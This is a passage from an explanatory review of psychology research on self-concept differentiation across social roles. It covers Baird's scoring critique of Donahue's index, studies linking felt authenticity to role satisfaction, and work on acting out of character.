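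One Chinese sample can't overturn a trend across 54 samples. The comparison is also imprecise. The Chinese correlation of .30, from 158 people, is compatible with a true value from about .15 to .44. Lutz and Ross's correlation of .26 for depression, from 260 people, is compatible with about .14 to .37. These ranges overlap so much that the link could be considerably stronger in either population. The two groups differ by about fifty years in age as well as in culture. A fair test would require giving the same questionnaire to similar people in both countries.

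The retirees' age also affects what their ratings mean. Zhu and colleagues told people who no longer had a role to recall what they had been like in it. An 85-year-old woman who lost her parents at 40 and retired at 60 is probably describing herself at those ages when she rates herself as a daughter and as a worker. Some of the difference between the two ratings may come from how she changed over those 20 years.

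Zhu and colleagues also tried to explain why differentiation goes with poor well-being. They gave the retirees a questionnaire on inner harmony, with statements such as "I feel that my current situation is far from what I expected". More differentiated retirees felt less harmony, with a correlation of −.34. When they controlled for harmony and the retirees' former rank at the university, the link between differentiation and well-being shrank from −.38 to −.22. They conclude that seeing oneself differently across roles makes people feel at odds with themselves, which lowers their well-being.

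But a person who says that life has fallen far short of what he expected is already reporting dissatisfaction. The harmony questionnaire partly measures the dissatisfaction it is supposed to explain, so it was bound to account for some of the link.

The connection between differentiation and harmony also grew stronger with age. In Zhu and colleagues' model, it was negligible for retirees of about 62 but substantial for those of about 80. They suggest that the recently retired are too busy with grandchildren and art classes to dwell on their contradictions, while older people spend more time looking back over their lives. This is a sensible guess, but the researchers did not test it by asking retirees how much time they spend reminiscing.

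### What the correlation means for one person

Zhu and colleagues measured depression with 30 yes-or-no questions, and the average retiree scored about 5. The average differentiation score was 16, with a standard deviation of 13, so a person who scored 29 was more differentiated than most of the group. Given the correlation of .30, one would expect that person to have about 6 symptoms of depression instead of 5.

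How favourably people see themselves is a better guide to whether they are depressed than how differently they see themselves across roles. Yeo, Tan and colleagues (2023) combined 298 studies of adolescents and found a correlation of −.52 between favourable self-views and depression. In Lutz and Ross's sample, depression had a correlation of −.60 with self-esteem and .26 with differentiation. Self-esteem is more strongly related to depression partly because depression questionnaires usually ask about feeling worthless, which is close to asking about self-esteem. Still, anyone worried about Ruth would learn more by asking whether she likes herself than by asking whether she is the same at work and at home.

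### Does differentiation cause the distress?

Distress could cause differentiation. Depression changes how people see themselves, perhaps more in some roles than in others. A depressed student might rate herself as slow and careless at university, where she is falling behind, but still see herself as a kind friend. Her depression would then have moved her ratings for the two roles apart, and they would come together again when she recovered.

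A cold upbringing could also leave someone with both low self-esteem and a divided view of herself, even if neither affected the other. Lutz and Ross asked their students about their childhoods and found higher differentiation among those who remembered their mothers as more overprotective or either parent as less caring, with correlations between .18 and .22 in size. Such memories may be unreliable, but other researchers have found that people's accounts of their parents agree reasonably well with their siblings' accounts and don't change much with current mood.

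In these data, parenting explains only a little of the link. Fathers' care was the parenting measure most closely related to differentiation, yet holding it constant only weakens the correlation between differentiation and self-esteem from −.34 to about −.30. Self-concept clarity, which is how clear and confident people are about what they are like, is a stronger candidate explanation. In *The Divided Self Revisited*, Bigler, Neimeyer and Brown (2001) found that adjustment was more closely related to clarity than to differentiation, both in 133 students and in 31 psychiatric inpatients.

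In nearly all of these studies, the same person also provides both measures. Ruth rates her traits and then her mood, so anything that affects how she answers questionnaires can make her self-concept and her mood look connected. Ratings from her friends or colleagues would help. If people who know Ruth in different roles disagreed about what she is like, and she was also more depressed than most, the way she answers questionnaires could not explain the link.

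A better long-term study would measure both differentiation and adjustment at every stage. Researchers could then check whether students whose self-ratings vary more across roles at 20 are more depressed at 25 than students who started out equally depressed. They could also check whether depression at 20 predicts a rise in differentiation. Something else, such as a divorce at 22, could still have changed both.

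Researchers could address that with an experiment. They might randomly assign half of a group to spend a few weeks writing about what stays the same in them across roles, while the rest write about something else. If the first group's self-ratings became more alike across roles and their mood improved more than the others', that would be some evidence that differentiation had been making them unhappy. It would not be proof, because writing about one's own constancy might itself cheer people up.

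## Is the link an effect of how differentiation is scored?

Much of the link is probably an effect of scoring. In his 2003 master's thesis, Baird found that the link with well-being nearly vanished once he controlled for people's average self-ratings. He published the argument with Le and Lucas in 2006 as *On the Nature of Intraindividual Personality Variability*. Unhappy students tend to rate themselves nearer the middle of the scale, and the usual scoring methods give people in the middle higher differentiation scores, even if they change no more between roles than anyone else.

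### How unhappiness could raise the score

Donahue's index depends on how much a person's ratings differ between traits, as well as how much they change between roles, which is why Baird's two invented respondents got such different scores. This matters because differences between trait ratings are probably related to well-being. A contented student will tend to rate herself high on "warm" and "dependable" and low on "rude" and "insecure", while an unhappy one may give all four a middling rating.

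Baird's first study fits this. Students whose ratings differed more from one adjective to the next were more satisfied with their lives (r = .17). They also had more positive affect, or pleasant moods such as joy and pride (r = .22), and less negative affect, or unpleasant moods such as sadness and anger (r = −.27).

The argument implies that sharper contrasts lower a person's score on Donahue's index, but the thesis reports a positive correlation between the two (.24). The thesis may have left out a minus sign, or students who use more of the scale may also change their ratings more between roles, which would raise their scores by more than the sharper contrasts lower them.

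The cross-role standard deviation ignores contrasts between adjectives, but people who rate themselves near the end of a scale have little room to vary. If as many people were near the bottom as near the top, high and low averages would both go with consistency, and the effect on the correlation with well-being might cancel out. On most of Baird's adjectives, though, the students' ratings were concentrated towards one end. Most students averaged 2 or more for "trustful" on a scale from 0 to 4, and very few rated themselves as consistently untrustful, so those with the most room to vary were the ones who saw themselves as less trustful than their classmates. Students' average ratings for "trustful" correlated −.54 with the spread of their ratings. Across all 20 adjectives, the absolute correlation between average and spread had a mean of .35.

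Average self-ratings are also among psychologists' best predictors of well-being. In Baird's first study, Neuroticism correlated .71 with negative affect and −.39 with life satisfaction. Magee and Biesanz's *Toward understanding the relationship between personality and well-being states and traits* cites earlier research in which the Big Five together accounted for 39 to 48 per cent of the variation in subjective well-being, roughly how satisfied people are and how good they feel.

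A student with a low opinion of herself would rate herself lower on most of the favourable adjectives, which would leave her ratings more room to vary across roles. She would also report worse moods. Differentiation scores would therefore be correlated with unhappiness even if seeing oneself differently across roles did no harm.

### The correction

To compare people only with others who have the same average, Baird took each adjective in turn, plotted every student's average rating across the six roles against the standard deviation of those ratings, and fitted a curve through the points. The curve needs a squared term because a straight line can't rise towards the middle of the scale and fall again at the far end. The score for one adjective is the distance between a student's actual spread and the curve:

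*corrected spread = actual standard deviation − (a + b × average + c × average²)*

The numbers *a*, *b* and *c* are the values that make the curve best fit the whole sample. Averaging the result over all 20 adjectives gives the corrected standard deviation. A student scores above 0 if her ratings vary more than is typical for people with her averages, and below 0 if they vary less.

Suppose Anna rates herself 4, 4, 4, 4, 3 and 3 for "trustful" in the six roles, and Ben rates himself 3, 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2. Their standard deviations are almost the same, .52 and .55, but Anna's average is 3.67 and Ben's is 2.5. If the curve gives a typical spread of .35 at Anna's average and .80 at Ben's, subtracting it gives Anna a score of .17 and Ben a score of −.25. Anna varies more than most people who consider themselves very trustful, while Ben varies less than most people who rate themselves near the middle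 of the scale.

### What happened to the correlations

The first study had 270 psychology students, about three-quarters of them women. They rated themselves in each role and answered questionnaires about their usual moods and their satisfaction with life, with statements such as "The conditions of my life are excellent." The 105 people in the second study, which used palmtop computers, answered the same questionnaires.

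| | Donahue's index | Cross-role standard deviation | Corrected standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First study** | | | |
| Positive affect | −.44 | −.25 | .03 |
| Negative affect | .41 | .19 | .04 |
| Life satisfaction | −.35 | −.21 | −.02 |
| **Second study** | | | |
| Positive affect | −.28 | −.19 | .01 |
| Negative affect | .31 | .19 | .09 |
| Life satisfaction | −.30 | −.22 | −.09 |

With Donahue's index, Baird found about as strong a link as earlier researchers had, so his students weren't unusual. The correlations shrank when he measured the spread directly with the standard deviation, and shrank again when he corrected it. Correlations with the moods that people in the second study reported during the week shrank too. For negative affect, the correlation fell from .49 with Donahue's index to .11 with the corrected standard deviation.

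In a sample the size of the first study's, a correlation of up to about .15 between differentiation and poorer adjustment could go undetected, so these results don't prove that the true correlation is exactly zero. But a correlation as strong as those found with Donahue's index would almost certainly have shown up.

In the first study, the corrected and uncorrected standard deviations correlated at .85, so the two measures were still closely related. The figures in the thesis imply that the correction removed a little over a quarter of the variation in the uncorrected score. The removed part, which depends only on students' average ratings, correlated about −.5 with positive affect, while the rest had no noticeable relation to it.

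If Baird is right, some findings about the personalities of highly differentiated people need re-examining. Donahue and colleagues found them to be more neurotic, less agreeable and less conscientious, and took this as a sign of trouble with social norms. Baird found the same pattern using Donahue's index, with correlations of .35 for Neuroticism, −.19 for Agreeableness and −.27 for Conscientiousness. With the corrected standard deviation, they were .06, .12 and −.13. Only the link with Conscientiousness, though weak, kept its direction and remained statistically significant.

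Scoring could also help explain why women who were poorly adjusted at 21 had high differentiation scores at 52. A woman who was still anxious and unsure of herself at 52 might have rated herself closer to the middle of the scale and so scored higher on Donahue's index, whether or not she saw herself differently at work and at home.

### Change during an actual week

In the second study, Baird examined whether people who actually see themselves differently from one role to another are less happy. He sorted each person's momentary self-ratings by the role they were in at the time, averaged them within each role, and calculated how much the averages differed. As described in the section on measurement, the corrected questionnaire score was the only one significantly related to these differences, and the relation was weak.

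People whose self-ratings differed more between roles during the week did not report worse well-being. After Baird corrected these scores in the same way, they correlated .14 with positive affect, −.10 with negative affect and .11 with life satisfaction. All three correlations point slightly towards better well-being, but each could easily be due to chance.

This is probably not strong evidence against the fragmentation view, because a single week gives a poor measure of how much a person changes between roles. How much people's extraversion varied between roles in one week barely predicted how much it varied in another (r = .12). A measure that unreliable can't correlate strongly with anything. If a person's long-run tendency to change between roles had a true correlation of −.30 with life satisfaction, this measure would show only about −.10, which would be hard to distinguish from zero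 with about a hundred people.

Moment-to-moment variation, regardless of role, is a steadier measure. People who varied more by the corrected score reported somewhat more positive affect in general (r = .27), the opposite of what the fragmentation view predicts. But they did not report noticeably more positive affect during the week itself (r = .08), and the first correlation was the only significant one among many, so it could be due to chance.

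### Is a moderate amount best?

Using the corrected standard deviation, Baird found signs of the curve that Block had failed to find in 1961. Students with moderate scores were more satisfied with their lives than those at either extreme. The curve was statistically significant in both studies, at the 1 per cent level in the first and the 5 per cent level in the second. The curves for positive and negative affect bent the same way but weren't significant at the 5 per cent level in either study. Baird calls the results "by no means conclusive".

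The correction may even produce such a curve by itself. Someone who averages close to 4 on a favourable adjective can't vary much, and the correction predicts little variation for her, so her corrected spread will be close to 0. Someone who averages 2 might give the same rating in every role or swing between the ends of the scale, so her corrected spread can be far below or far above 0. The extreme values, high and low, therefore come mostly from people with middling self-ratings, who tend to be less satisfied with life. People with very favourable self-ratings tend to be more satisfied, and they mostly have moderate values. Satisfaction would then peak at moderate values even if variation between roles had no effect on anyone.

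Researchers could test this by comparing people with similar average self-ratings. The curve would be more convincing if, among people who see themselves as equally trustful, organized and so on, both the rigid and the highly changeable were less satisfied than the rest. Researchers would also need to show that satisfaction falls at each end, because a curve can be statistically significant even when satisfaction drops steeply on one side and stays flat on the other.

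### Does the correction remove too much?

Baird raises an objection to his own method. If being neurotic makes people see themselves differently in different roles, then neuroticism would be one of the reasons that differentiated people are unhappy, and a correction that removes it would hide a real connection.

He answers that he never controls for a person's overall level of Neuroticism. He uses the average for "irritable" to adjust only the spread for "irritable". An irritable student may still rate herself as organized at work and disorganized at home, and her high average for "irritable" doesn't reduce her corrected spread for "organized". People high in Neuroticism can therefore have high corrected scores. In the second study, the corrected score correlated .21 with Neuroticism and −.20 with Extraversion.

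This answers the objection only in part. Several of the adjectives measure the same trait, and a student who rates herself as irritable will often rate herself as insecure and vulnerable too. Baird uses her average rating on each adjective to adjust the spread of her ratings on that adjective. Although he never uses her Neuroticism score itself, these adjustments together still remove much of what it contributes.

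A harder problem is that a person's average partly depends on how much she varies. A student who rates herself 4 for "trustful" in five roles and 0 as a daughter has an average of 3.33 and a standard deviation of 1.63. The correction treats some of that spread as expected for an average of 3.33, but her average is below 4 only because of her rating as a daughter. If her relationship with her parents is making her miserable, the correction removes part of the link Baird is looking for.

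The correction would still leave most of her spread, however. If people with her average typically have a spread of .60, her corrected spread is 1.03, which is very high. A sample with many students like her should therefore show a link between corrected scores and unhappiness, though a weaker one than the original, but Baird found almost none. The corrected score also predicted people's self-ratings during an ordinary week better than Donahue's index did, which is hard to explain if the correction mainly removed real differences between people. This is fairly good evidence that Donahue's index is the worse measure, though the corrected score's small advantage over the uncorrected standard deviation could be chance.

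A practical drawback of the corrected score is that Anna would get a different score if she gave the same answers in another study, because the curve comes from the sample. Baird recommends large samples, which make the curve more dependable. Another solution would be to divide each person's spread by the largest spread possible at their average. Anna's ratings average 3.67, and the most varied set with that average is five 4s and a 2. That set has a standard deviation of .82, so her .52 is about 63 per cent of the maximum. Ben's is about 28 per cent. These percentages would stay the same whoever else was in the study.

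### Later tests

According to Baird's 2006 doctoral dissertation, the article Baird wrote with Le and Lucas reached the same conclusion as the dissertation. A questionnaire measure of how differently people saw themselves across roles predicted how much their self-reported behaviour varied from moment to moment, but neither the questionnaire measure nor the variation in behaviour correlated with subjective well-being.

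The dissertation includes two more studies that use only the corrected scores. In the first, 149 students rated themselves on 15 adjectives in four roles. Those whose ratings varied more across roles were no less satisfied with their friends and family (r = .01). This is relevant to Lutz and Ross's finding that students with high uncorrected scores were lonelier, although satisfaction with relationships isn't quite the same as not being lonely.

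In the second study, of 252 students, those whose self-ratings varied more across roles did have lower well-being, which Baird measured with questionnaires on mood, self-esteem, depression, optimism and anxiety. But students whose answers varied more across the items of an ordinary personality test had higher well-being. The two kinds of variation correlated at .47, and Baird analyzed them together, so each result reflects only the part of one kind that doesn't overlap with the other. The finding about roles is therefore weaker support for the fragmentation view than it may seem. Still, it shows that correcting for average ratings doesn't always remove the link.

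Baird thought both results might come from a general habit of varying one's answers. In the first study, he had asked students to rate four characters from *The Simpsons* on ten adjectives and to say how satisfied they were with 25 ordinary things. In the second, students again rated ordinary things, described how a close friend behaves in general, at work and with strangers, and reported each day how sunny, windy and cold it was. These students all lived in the same city, so their weather reports should have varied by about the same amount.

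Students who described themselves more differently across roles also gave more varied ratings of the cartoon characters (r = .45), of the ordinary things (.47 and .40 in the two studies) and of their friend (.59). They also reported slightly more changeable weather (.15). When Baird held this general tendency to give varied ratings constant, variation across roles no longer predicted lower well-being, and variation across test items no longer predicted higher well-being.

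The friend ratings may capture more than an answering habit. A student who believes that people change with their company may notice this in both herself and her friend, and she could be right about both. Holding the friend ratings constant would then remove some real differentiation along with the habit. This explanation is much harder to apply to the ratings of cartoon characters and the weather. Baird suggests that the habit itself could reflect rigid or impulsive ways of making decisions.

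The habit of varying one's answers also weakens the best evidence that the corrected score measures something real. In the dissertation, people whose self-ratings varied more across roles gave more varied daily reports about themselves over the following two weeks (r = .57), but the questionnaire no longer predicted the daily reports once Baird allowed for the habit. The habit could also explain the weaker agreement between questionnaire and palmtop in his thesis, since people who like to vary their answers can do so on a small screen as well as on paper.

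The thesis, the article and the dissertation all come from Baird and his colleagues at Michigan State University and rely on self-reports. Other researchers have since used both of his precautions. *Assessing Validity and Bias of Within-Person Variability in Affect and Personality* adjusts each person's variability for their average, compares it with measures such as life satisfaction, self-esteem and rumination, and then repeats the comparison controlling for how much the person's ratings of images vary.

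A related difficulty arises in research on whether neurotic people's moods are more changeable. *Neuroticism is Associated With Greater Affective Variability at High Levels of Momentary Affective Well-Being* (Wenzel, Ringwald and colleagues, 2024) found that neurotic people's moods varied more than others' at high levels of well-being and less at low levels. A single score for how much someone's mood varies would not show this difference if it ignored their usual level.

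*The divided self and psychological (mal) adjustment*, a 2013 meta-analysis of 54 samples, appeared ten years after the thesis, but its abstract doesn't mention scoring. Averaging published correlations couldn't test Baird's objection anyway, because the corrected score requires each participant's rating of every adjective in every role.

Scoring might even explain part of the difference between cultures that the meta-analysis found. In cultures where people are used to speaking well of themselves, contented students may rate themselves very high on good traits and very low on bad ones, which would lower their scores on Donahue's index. Contented students in cultures that value modesty might rate themselves nearly as moderately as unhappy students do, so the two groups' scores would differ less. This is speculation, but researchers who still have the original ratings from several countries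 could test it by calculating the corrected score in each sample and checking whether the cultural difference remains.

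## Felt authenticity and consistency across roles

Being true to oneself can mean acting in line with one's traits, so that a talkative person is talkative in every role. It can also mean feeling that one's actions are freely chosen and express who one is, which psychologists call felt authenticity. Ruth might be far quieter at work than among friends and feel entirely herself in both places. She might also be equally cheerful everywhere but not feel like herself, because she is afraid to act any other way.

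In *Changing Ourselves*, Sutton traces the two meanings of authenticity to different philosophies. Essentialists think each person has a true self to discover and then act on consistently. Existentialists think people create themselves through their decisions, so a person can change a great deal and remain authentic as long as she owns those decisions.

A self-concept differentiation score measures only how consistently people describe themselves across roles, so it can't distinguish William James's officer, who is stern only with his soldiers, from his frightened man, who is hiding something. Asking people how authentic they feel in each role might separate the two. If putting on an act is what makes people unhappy, differentiation could be linked to poor adjustment only because people who put on an act in some roles also describe themselves differently in those roles.

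### Resembling one's general self

Sheldon and colleagues report that Roberts and Donahue (1994) compared each person's roles and found that people were more satisfied with the roles in which their trait ratings were closer to their ratings of themselves in general. If Ruth rates her traits as a friend much as she rates them in general, but rates them differently as an employee, she is probably happier with her friendships than with her job.

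Comparing roles within one person, rather than comparing different people, helps rule out general gloominess as an explanation. Someone who is gloomy about everything will rate all her roles as unsatisfying, so her gloom can't explain why she prefers one to another. But an unpleasant job could still make someone tense and careless at work. Since most people describe themselves favourably in general, she would then resemble her general self less at work because she was unhappy there, rather than being unhappy because she resembled it less.

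### How authentic students felt in five roles

In 1997, Sheldon and colleagues compared consistency with felt authenticity, first in 193 students and then in another 116. After rating their traits in each role, students rated from 1 to 9 how much they agreed that the way they were in that role was an authentic part of who they were, was meaningful and valuable to them, and was freely chosen. They also rated whether they were like that only because they had to be, and whether they felt tense and pressured in that part of their lives. Agreeing with these last two items lowered the authenticity score.

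The students felt most authentic as friends and least authentic as students and employees. They also described different personalities in different roles. These are the average trait scores in the first study:

| Trait | Student | Employee | Son or daughter | Friend | Romantic partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 54.1 | 61.8 | 62.6 | 64.4 | 62.9 |
| Neuroticism | 14.5 | 12.7 | 12.2 | 11.2 | 13.0 |
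| Agreeableness | 60.6 | 63.9 | 59.3 | 63.5 | 63.4 |
| Conscientiousness | 71.9 | 77.0 | 70.6 | 66.6 | 70.3 |
| Openness to Experience | 27.3 | 28.5 | 28.7 | 29.2 | 29.6 |

Each score is a sum of ratings, and the number of adjectives differs between traits, so only scores in the same row are comparable. On average, students were liveliest and least distressed among friends, and most conscientious at work. The second study found almost the same pattern. Students who scored higher than their classmates on any of the five traits in one role also tended to score higher on it in the others, even though the average scores changed from role to role.

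Sheldon and colleagues then examined whether students' traits in a role were related to how authentic they felt in it. They tested all 25 combinations of five traits and five roles. For example, they tested whether students who felt especially authentic as friends, given their average authenticity, were also especially extraverted as friends, given their average extraversion. Authenticity predicted the trait in 23 of the 25 tests. The exceptions were conscientiousness as an employee and as a romantic partner. In the second study, authenticity predicted the trait in 16 of the 25 tests.

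Chance alone would produce about one significant result in 25 tests, so there is clearly a connection, although the tests overlap because they use the same students' answers. The number of significant results depends somewhat on how one measures a student's usual level of a trait. When Sheldon and colleagues used students' general self-ratings instead of their average ratings across roles, they found 19 significant results in the first study and 13 in the second.

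In roles where students felt more authentic, they described themselves as more extraverted, agreeable, conscientious and open, and as less neurotic. Sheldon and colleagues suggest that people behave differently when they feel constrained than when they feel comfortable and genuine. A teenager, for instance, may be much less outgoing with a potential boyfriend than with her friends because she doesn't yet feel she can be herself with him. The researchers acknowledge that their data can't show that authenticity causes these differences. All five differences are also socially desirable, so students may have felt more authentic in roles where they liked themselves better.

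The averages in the table show that felt authenticity alone doesn't explain how students' traits differ across roles. Students felt most authentic as friends but were least conscientious in that role. They were most conscientious as employees, where they felt much less authentic. This fits the specialization view, since an employer expects punctuality whether or not the employee feels like herself, while friends are more forgiving.

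### What predicts satisfaction with a role

Students' satisfaction with a role correlated much more strongly with felt authenticity than with consistency. This table gives the correlations in both studies. "Similarity" is the correlation between a student's trait profile in the role and their general profile.

| Role | Authenticity, first study | Similarity, first study | Authenticity, second study | Similarity, second study |
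|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | .53 | .21 | .45 | .30 |
| Employee | .56 | .32 | .72 | .53 |
| Son or daughter | .83 | .34 | .56 | .35 |
| Friend | .60 | .21 | .51 | .13 |
| Romantic partner | .61 | .37 | .60 | .36 |

When Sheldon and colleagues entered authenticity and similarity together in the first study, authenticity predicted satisfaction in all five roles. Similarity was no longer associated with greater satisfaction in any role, and in the student role it was associated with slightly less. In the second study, they also asked students how much stress and strain they felt in each role. Authenticity was a significant predictor in all 15 tests, and similarity in only three.

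So felt authenticity may explain Roberts and Donahue's finding. If Ruth is unlike her usual self at work and dislikes her job, feeling unable to be herself there could be causing both. If she is quiet at work but comfortable with that, these results give no reason to expect her to be less satisfied.

This comparison somewhat favored authenticity over similarity, however, because the authenticity items overlap with satisfaction. Someone who agrees that a role is valuable to her and doesn't make her tense has nearly said that she is satisfied with it. In the first study, authenticity and satisfaction correlated at .83 for the role of son or daughter. Given the reliability of the authenticity score, the correlation could hardly have exceeded .91 even if the satisfaction rating had been free of error, so the two measures were almost interchangeable for that role. Similarity is calculated from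 40 adjectives and has no such overlap with satisfaction.

### Both predict well-being

Students whose self-ratings varied more across roles felt less authentic on average, with correlations of −.61 in the first study and −.59 in the second. These correlations are strong for personality research, and they suggest that many highly differentiated students were not content with being different in different roles, as James's officer was.

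Authenticity accounted for about half of the link between differentiation and well-being, although Sheldon and colleagues had expected it to account for all of it. In the first study, differentiation had correlations of .34 to .42 in size with anxiety, depression, stress, self-esteem and physical symptoms such as headaches. With authenticity held constant, the regression weights for differentiation were between .17 and .22 in size. A weight of .20 means that if two students feel equally authentic, the one who is a standard deviation more differentiated would be expected to score a fifth of a standard deviation worse. The weights for authenticity were between .19 and .35.

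This left a puzzle. If feeling inauthentic is the only thing that hurts, a student who feels authentic in every role shouldn't suffer from describing herself very differently in each. In their second study, Sheldon and colleagues therefore asked about role conflict, or how much one role clashes with another. For example, a student might feel that her parents' demands clash with her friends'. Participants rated the conflict in all ten pairs of roles from 1 to 9.

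More differentiated students reported more conflict, but the correlation was only .31. Donahue and colleagues had found no significant link between the conflict women reported at 43 and their differentiation at 52, though the women's roles may have changed a lot in those nine years. Harter and Monsour found that teenagers' conflict fell after ninth grade while their self-portraits kept diverging. These results suggest that seeing oneself differently across roles is distinct from feeling conflict.

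The next table shows the weights of differentiation, authenticity and role conflict when all three predict well-being together. Identity integration is how well people think their self-concept organizes their experience. An asterisk marks a weight significant at the 5 per cent level.

| Outcome | Differentiation | Authenticity | Role conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | .17 | −.28* | .16 |
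| Identity integration | −.16 | .29* | −.18* |
| Stress | .19 | −.21* | .20* |
| Self-esteem | −.17 | .20 | −.16 |
| Physical symptoms | .23* | −.08 | .33* |

Differentiation remained significant for only one of the five outcomes, physical symptoms. Sheldon and colleagues still concluded that people are best off when they feel authentic, experience little conflict and rate themselves very similarly across roles. By the usual standard of statistical significance, the claim about similar self-ratings looks weakly supported.

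But the weights are nearly as large as in the first study, where they were all significant. The studies differ mainly in size, with 116 students in the second and 193 in the first. In a sample the size of the first, all five weights would probably have been significant, one of them only just. Adding role conflict reduced them a little. Going by the published correlations, they would have been between about .18 and .29 without it. Conflict therefore explains a small part of the link between consistency and adjustment that remains after accounting for authenticity, and the second study was too small to show whether the rest of that link is more than chance.

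Sheldon and colleagues suggest that maintaining very different selves may be a strain even for people who feel authentic in all of them. Alternatively, their index may share the scoring fault that Baird later found in Donahue's. That fault could produce a link between the index and well-being no matter how many other causes they controlled for.

### Acting out of character

Sheldon and colleagues suggested that a person's true self and trait self are usually the same. If so, people should feel most authentic when they act in line with their traits. Fleeson and Wilt (2010) tested this in *The Relevance of Big Five Trait Content in Behavior to Subjective Authenticity* by asking people, in the laboratory and in daily life, how they were acting and how authentic they felt at the time.

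Nearly everyone felt more authentic when acting in extraverted, agreeable, conscientious, emotionally stable and intellectual ways, whatever their usual personality. Acting in line with their own traits did not make people feel more authentic. Wake Forest University's *Psychologist William Fleeson publishes new research on being authentic* gives the example of a shy person who is very outgoing at a party and is likely to feel that he is showing his true self.

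In Fleeson and Wilt's studies, introverts felt more authentic when they acted extraverted. This seems to contradict the finding that people are happier with roles in which they resemble their general selves. But most people rate their general selves favourably, so acting like themselves usually means acting well. A student who describes herself in general as kind, responsible and cheerful will match that description best in roles where she is kind, responsible and cheerful. The two differ only for people whose general profile includes something less desirable, such as introversion.

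Cooper, Sherman and colleagues separated the two in *Feeling Good and Authentic*. They first gave 210 students a standard questionnaire on six traits, roughly the Big Five plus honesty-humility. They then texted each student a link to a short survey eight times a day for a week. The students completed more than 8,000 valid surveys, rating how they were acting on each trait, how happy they were, how good they felt about themselves, and how authentic, or "true to myself", they felt.

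For each survey, Cooper and colleagues calculated how closely the pattern of a student's behaviour matched the pattern of their traits. They then repeated the calculation after subtracting the average student's pattern from both. If most students are more conscientious than emotional, for instance, anyone who acts that way will seem to be acting in character. Subtracting the average leaves only what is distinctive about a person, so the researchers could use the second score to test whether an unusually reserved student feels more authentic when she acts unusually reserved.

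Neither version had much to do with how authentic students felt from one moment to the next. A typical rise in how well a student's behaviour matched their traits went with a rise of about .04 points in authenticity on a scale from 1 to 7. By comparison, a one-point rise in happiness went with a rise of about a third of a point in authenticity, and a one-point rise in feeling good about oneself went with a rise of .39 points.

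Students who acted in character more than other students over the whole week felt somewhat more authentic. Cooper and colleagues also call this link tiny, but the figures in their article imply a correlation of roughly .2 to .3, as large as some of the correlations between differentiation and well-being. The link weakened when they controlled for happiness and self-esteem.

They may also have underestimated the effect of consistency, because they measured it crudely. Each survey had only one question per trait, so the match between traits and behaviour was calculated from six pairs of numbers. The average correlation between the two patterns was only about .11. Much of the mismatch is probably measurement error, which would hide part of any link with authenticity, though people's behaviour may really bear that little resemblance to their personalities. The questions about happiness and self-esteem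 had the same format as the one about authenticity, and students answered them all within a few minutes.

Still, Fleeson and Wilt used a different method, comparing one trait at a time, and came to the same conclusion. Researchers therefore shouldn't treat consistency across roles as a measure of whether someone feels authentic. The strong correlation that Sheldon and colleagues found doesn't contradict this, since students in their studies summed up each role from memory. A student who feels false at work may exaggerate how different she is there, whereas in a survey during a shift she reports only how she is acting now.

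Another possibility is that people judge their authenticity against how they see themselves at that moment, rather than against their average personality. According to *The Working Self-Concept and Authenticity*, an article from the International Society for the Science of Existential Psychology, only part of what people know about themselves is in mind at any time, and the situation affects which part. At work, Ruth may be thinking of herself as a careful listener. If she compares her behaviour with that self-image, being quiet in a meeting would feel authentic even though it differs from how she is in general.

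Or people may compare themselves with who they would like to be. Cooper and colleagues suggest this explanation for their results, and some people's own accounts fit it. ISSEP's *The Many Faces of State Authenticity* describes a study in which people wrote about a time when they felt most like their real selves. Stories about routine tasks, such as managing finances, were common, and the people who told them had felt good, thought well of themselves and been close to their ideal self.

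### Sixteen samples on personality change

Sutton combined 16 samples, with about 24,000 participants, to find out whether people whose traits or values change are better or worse off. She concluded that change isn't harmful and may help people feel authentic, but she had little evidence that this holds for differences between roles.

Most of the participants come from two large surveys that measured the same people's traits and well-being several years apart. Only five samples, with 881 people, concern trait change and authenticity. Their average correlation was .27, but they differed so much that the true average could plausibly be anywhere from −.02 to .51, a range that includes no link at all.

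Sutton also scored the direction of change rather than its size. Scores were positive for people whose traits moved in a favourable direction, such as towards greater extraversion or conscientiousness, negative for people whose traits moved the other way, and about zero for people who stayed the same. A positive correlation between this score and authenticity means that people whose traits improved felt more authentic than people whose traits got worse. It doesn't show whether people who changed a lot felt more authentic than people who stayed the same, so it doesn't support Sutton's remark that inflexibility goes with a lower sense of authenticity.

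Three of the five samples, with two-thirds of the participants, come from a 2020 paper by Ebrahimi, Kouchaki and Patrick. Their experiments influenced how well integrated people felt their work and home selves to be, which Sutton counted as a kind of trait change. But the paper's title sums up the result as "Low identity integration feels less authentic". If people feel less authentic when their work and home selves seem separate, that supports the fragmentation view, and it's odd to count it as evidence that change is good for authenticity.

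Only one of the five samples, a group of 191 British employees who described themselves at work and at home, compared people's trait ratings between roles. Sutton left out every study in which people rated several roles in one sitting, because comparing the roles directly may distort their answers. This precaution is reasonable given Baird's concerns about repeated questions, but it excludes nearly all the research on self-concept differentiation. She also left out measures of stress, anxiety and depression, which are among the outcomes most often linked to differentiation. The correlation of only .06 that she found between trait change and well-being therefore can't overturn the earlier findings.

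### Is feeling authentic just feeling good?

If people feel authentic whenever they are happy and behaving well, authenticity ratings may just be another measure of mood or self-esteem. Authenticity would then correlate with well-being only because both ratings measure feeling good. This would also help explain why authenticity predicted satisfaction better than consistency did.

Experiments give this objection some support. *Understanding the Relationship Between Perceived Authenticity and Well-Being* (Rivera, Christy and colleagues, 2019) describes research by Lenton and colleagues in which people felt more authentic in a good mood than in a bad one. Because the researchers induced the moods, mood must have affected authenticity, at least in part. The effect was the same whether or not people were usually cheerful, and changes in self-esteem didn't explain it.

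Mood may also explain why introverts feel authentic when they act extraverted. Fleeson and Wilt found evidence against this in 2010, according to Cooper and colleagues. But in an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Wilt and three colleagues describe newer studies that suggest mood does play a role. In the first, 97 students met once a week for ten weeks for activities such as playing Twister, discussing a painting and trying to solve the campus parking problem. They felt more authentic when they acted more extraverted, and positive feelings explained part of the connection.

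In the second study, 129 adults reported on themselves four times a day for 15 days. In the third, the researchers assigned 147 adults to spend a week being either bold, talkative and outgoing or calm, modest and quiet. This time, positive feelings explained nearly all of the connection between extraversion and authenticity, for introverts as well as extraverts. But the researchers assigned only the behaviour, not the mood, so talking more might have made people feel authentic, which then cheered them up. The statistics would look much the same in either case. The researchers also caution that acting extraverted for longer periods can tire introverts, so feeling authentic for a week isn't a reason for quiet people to change.

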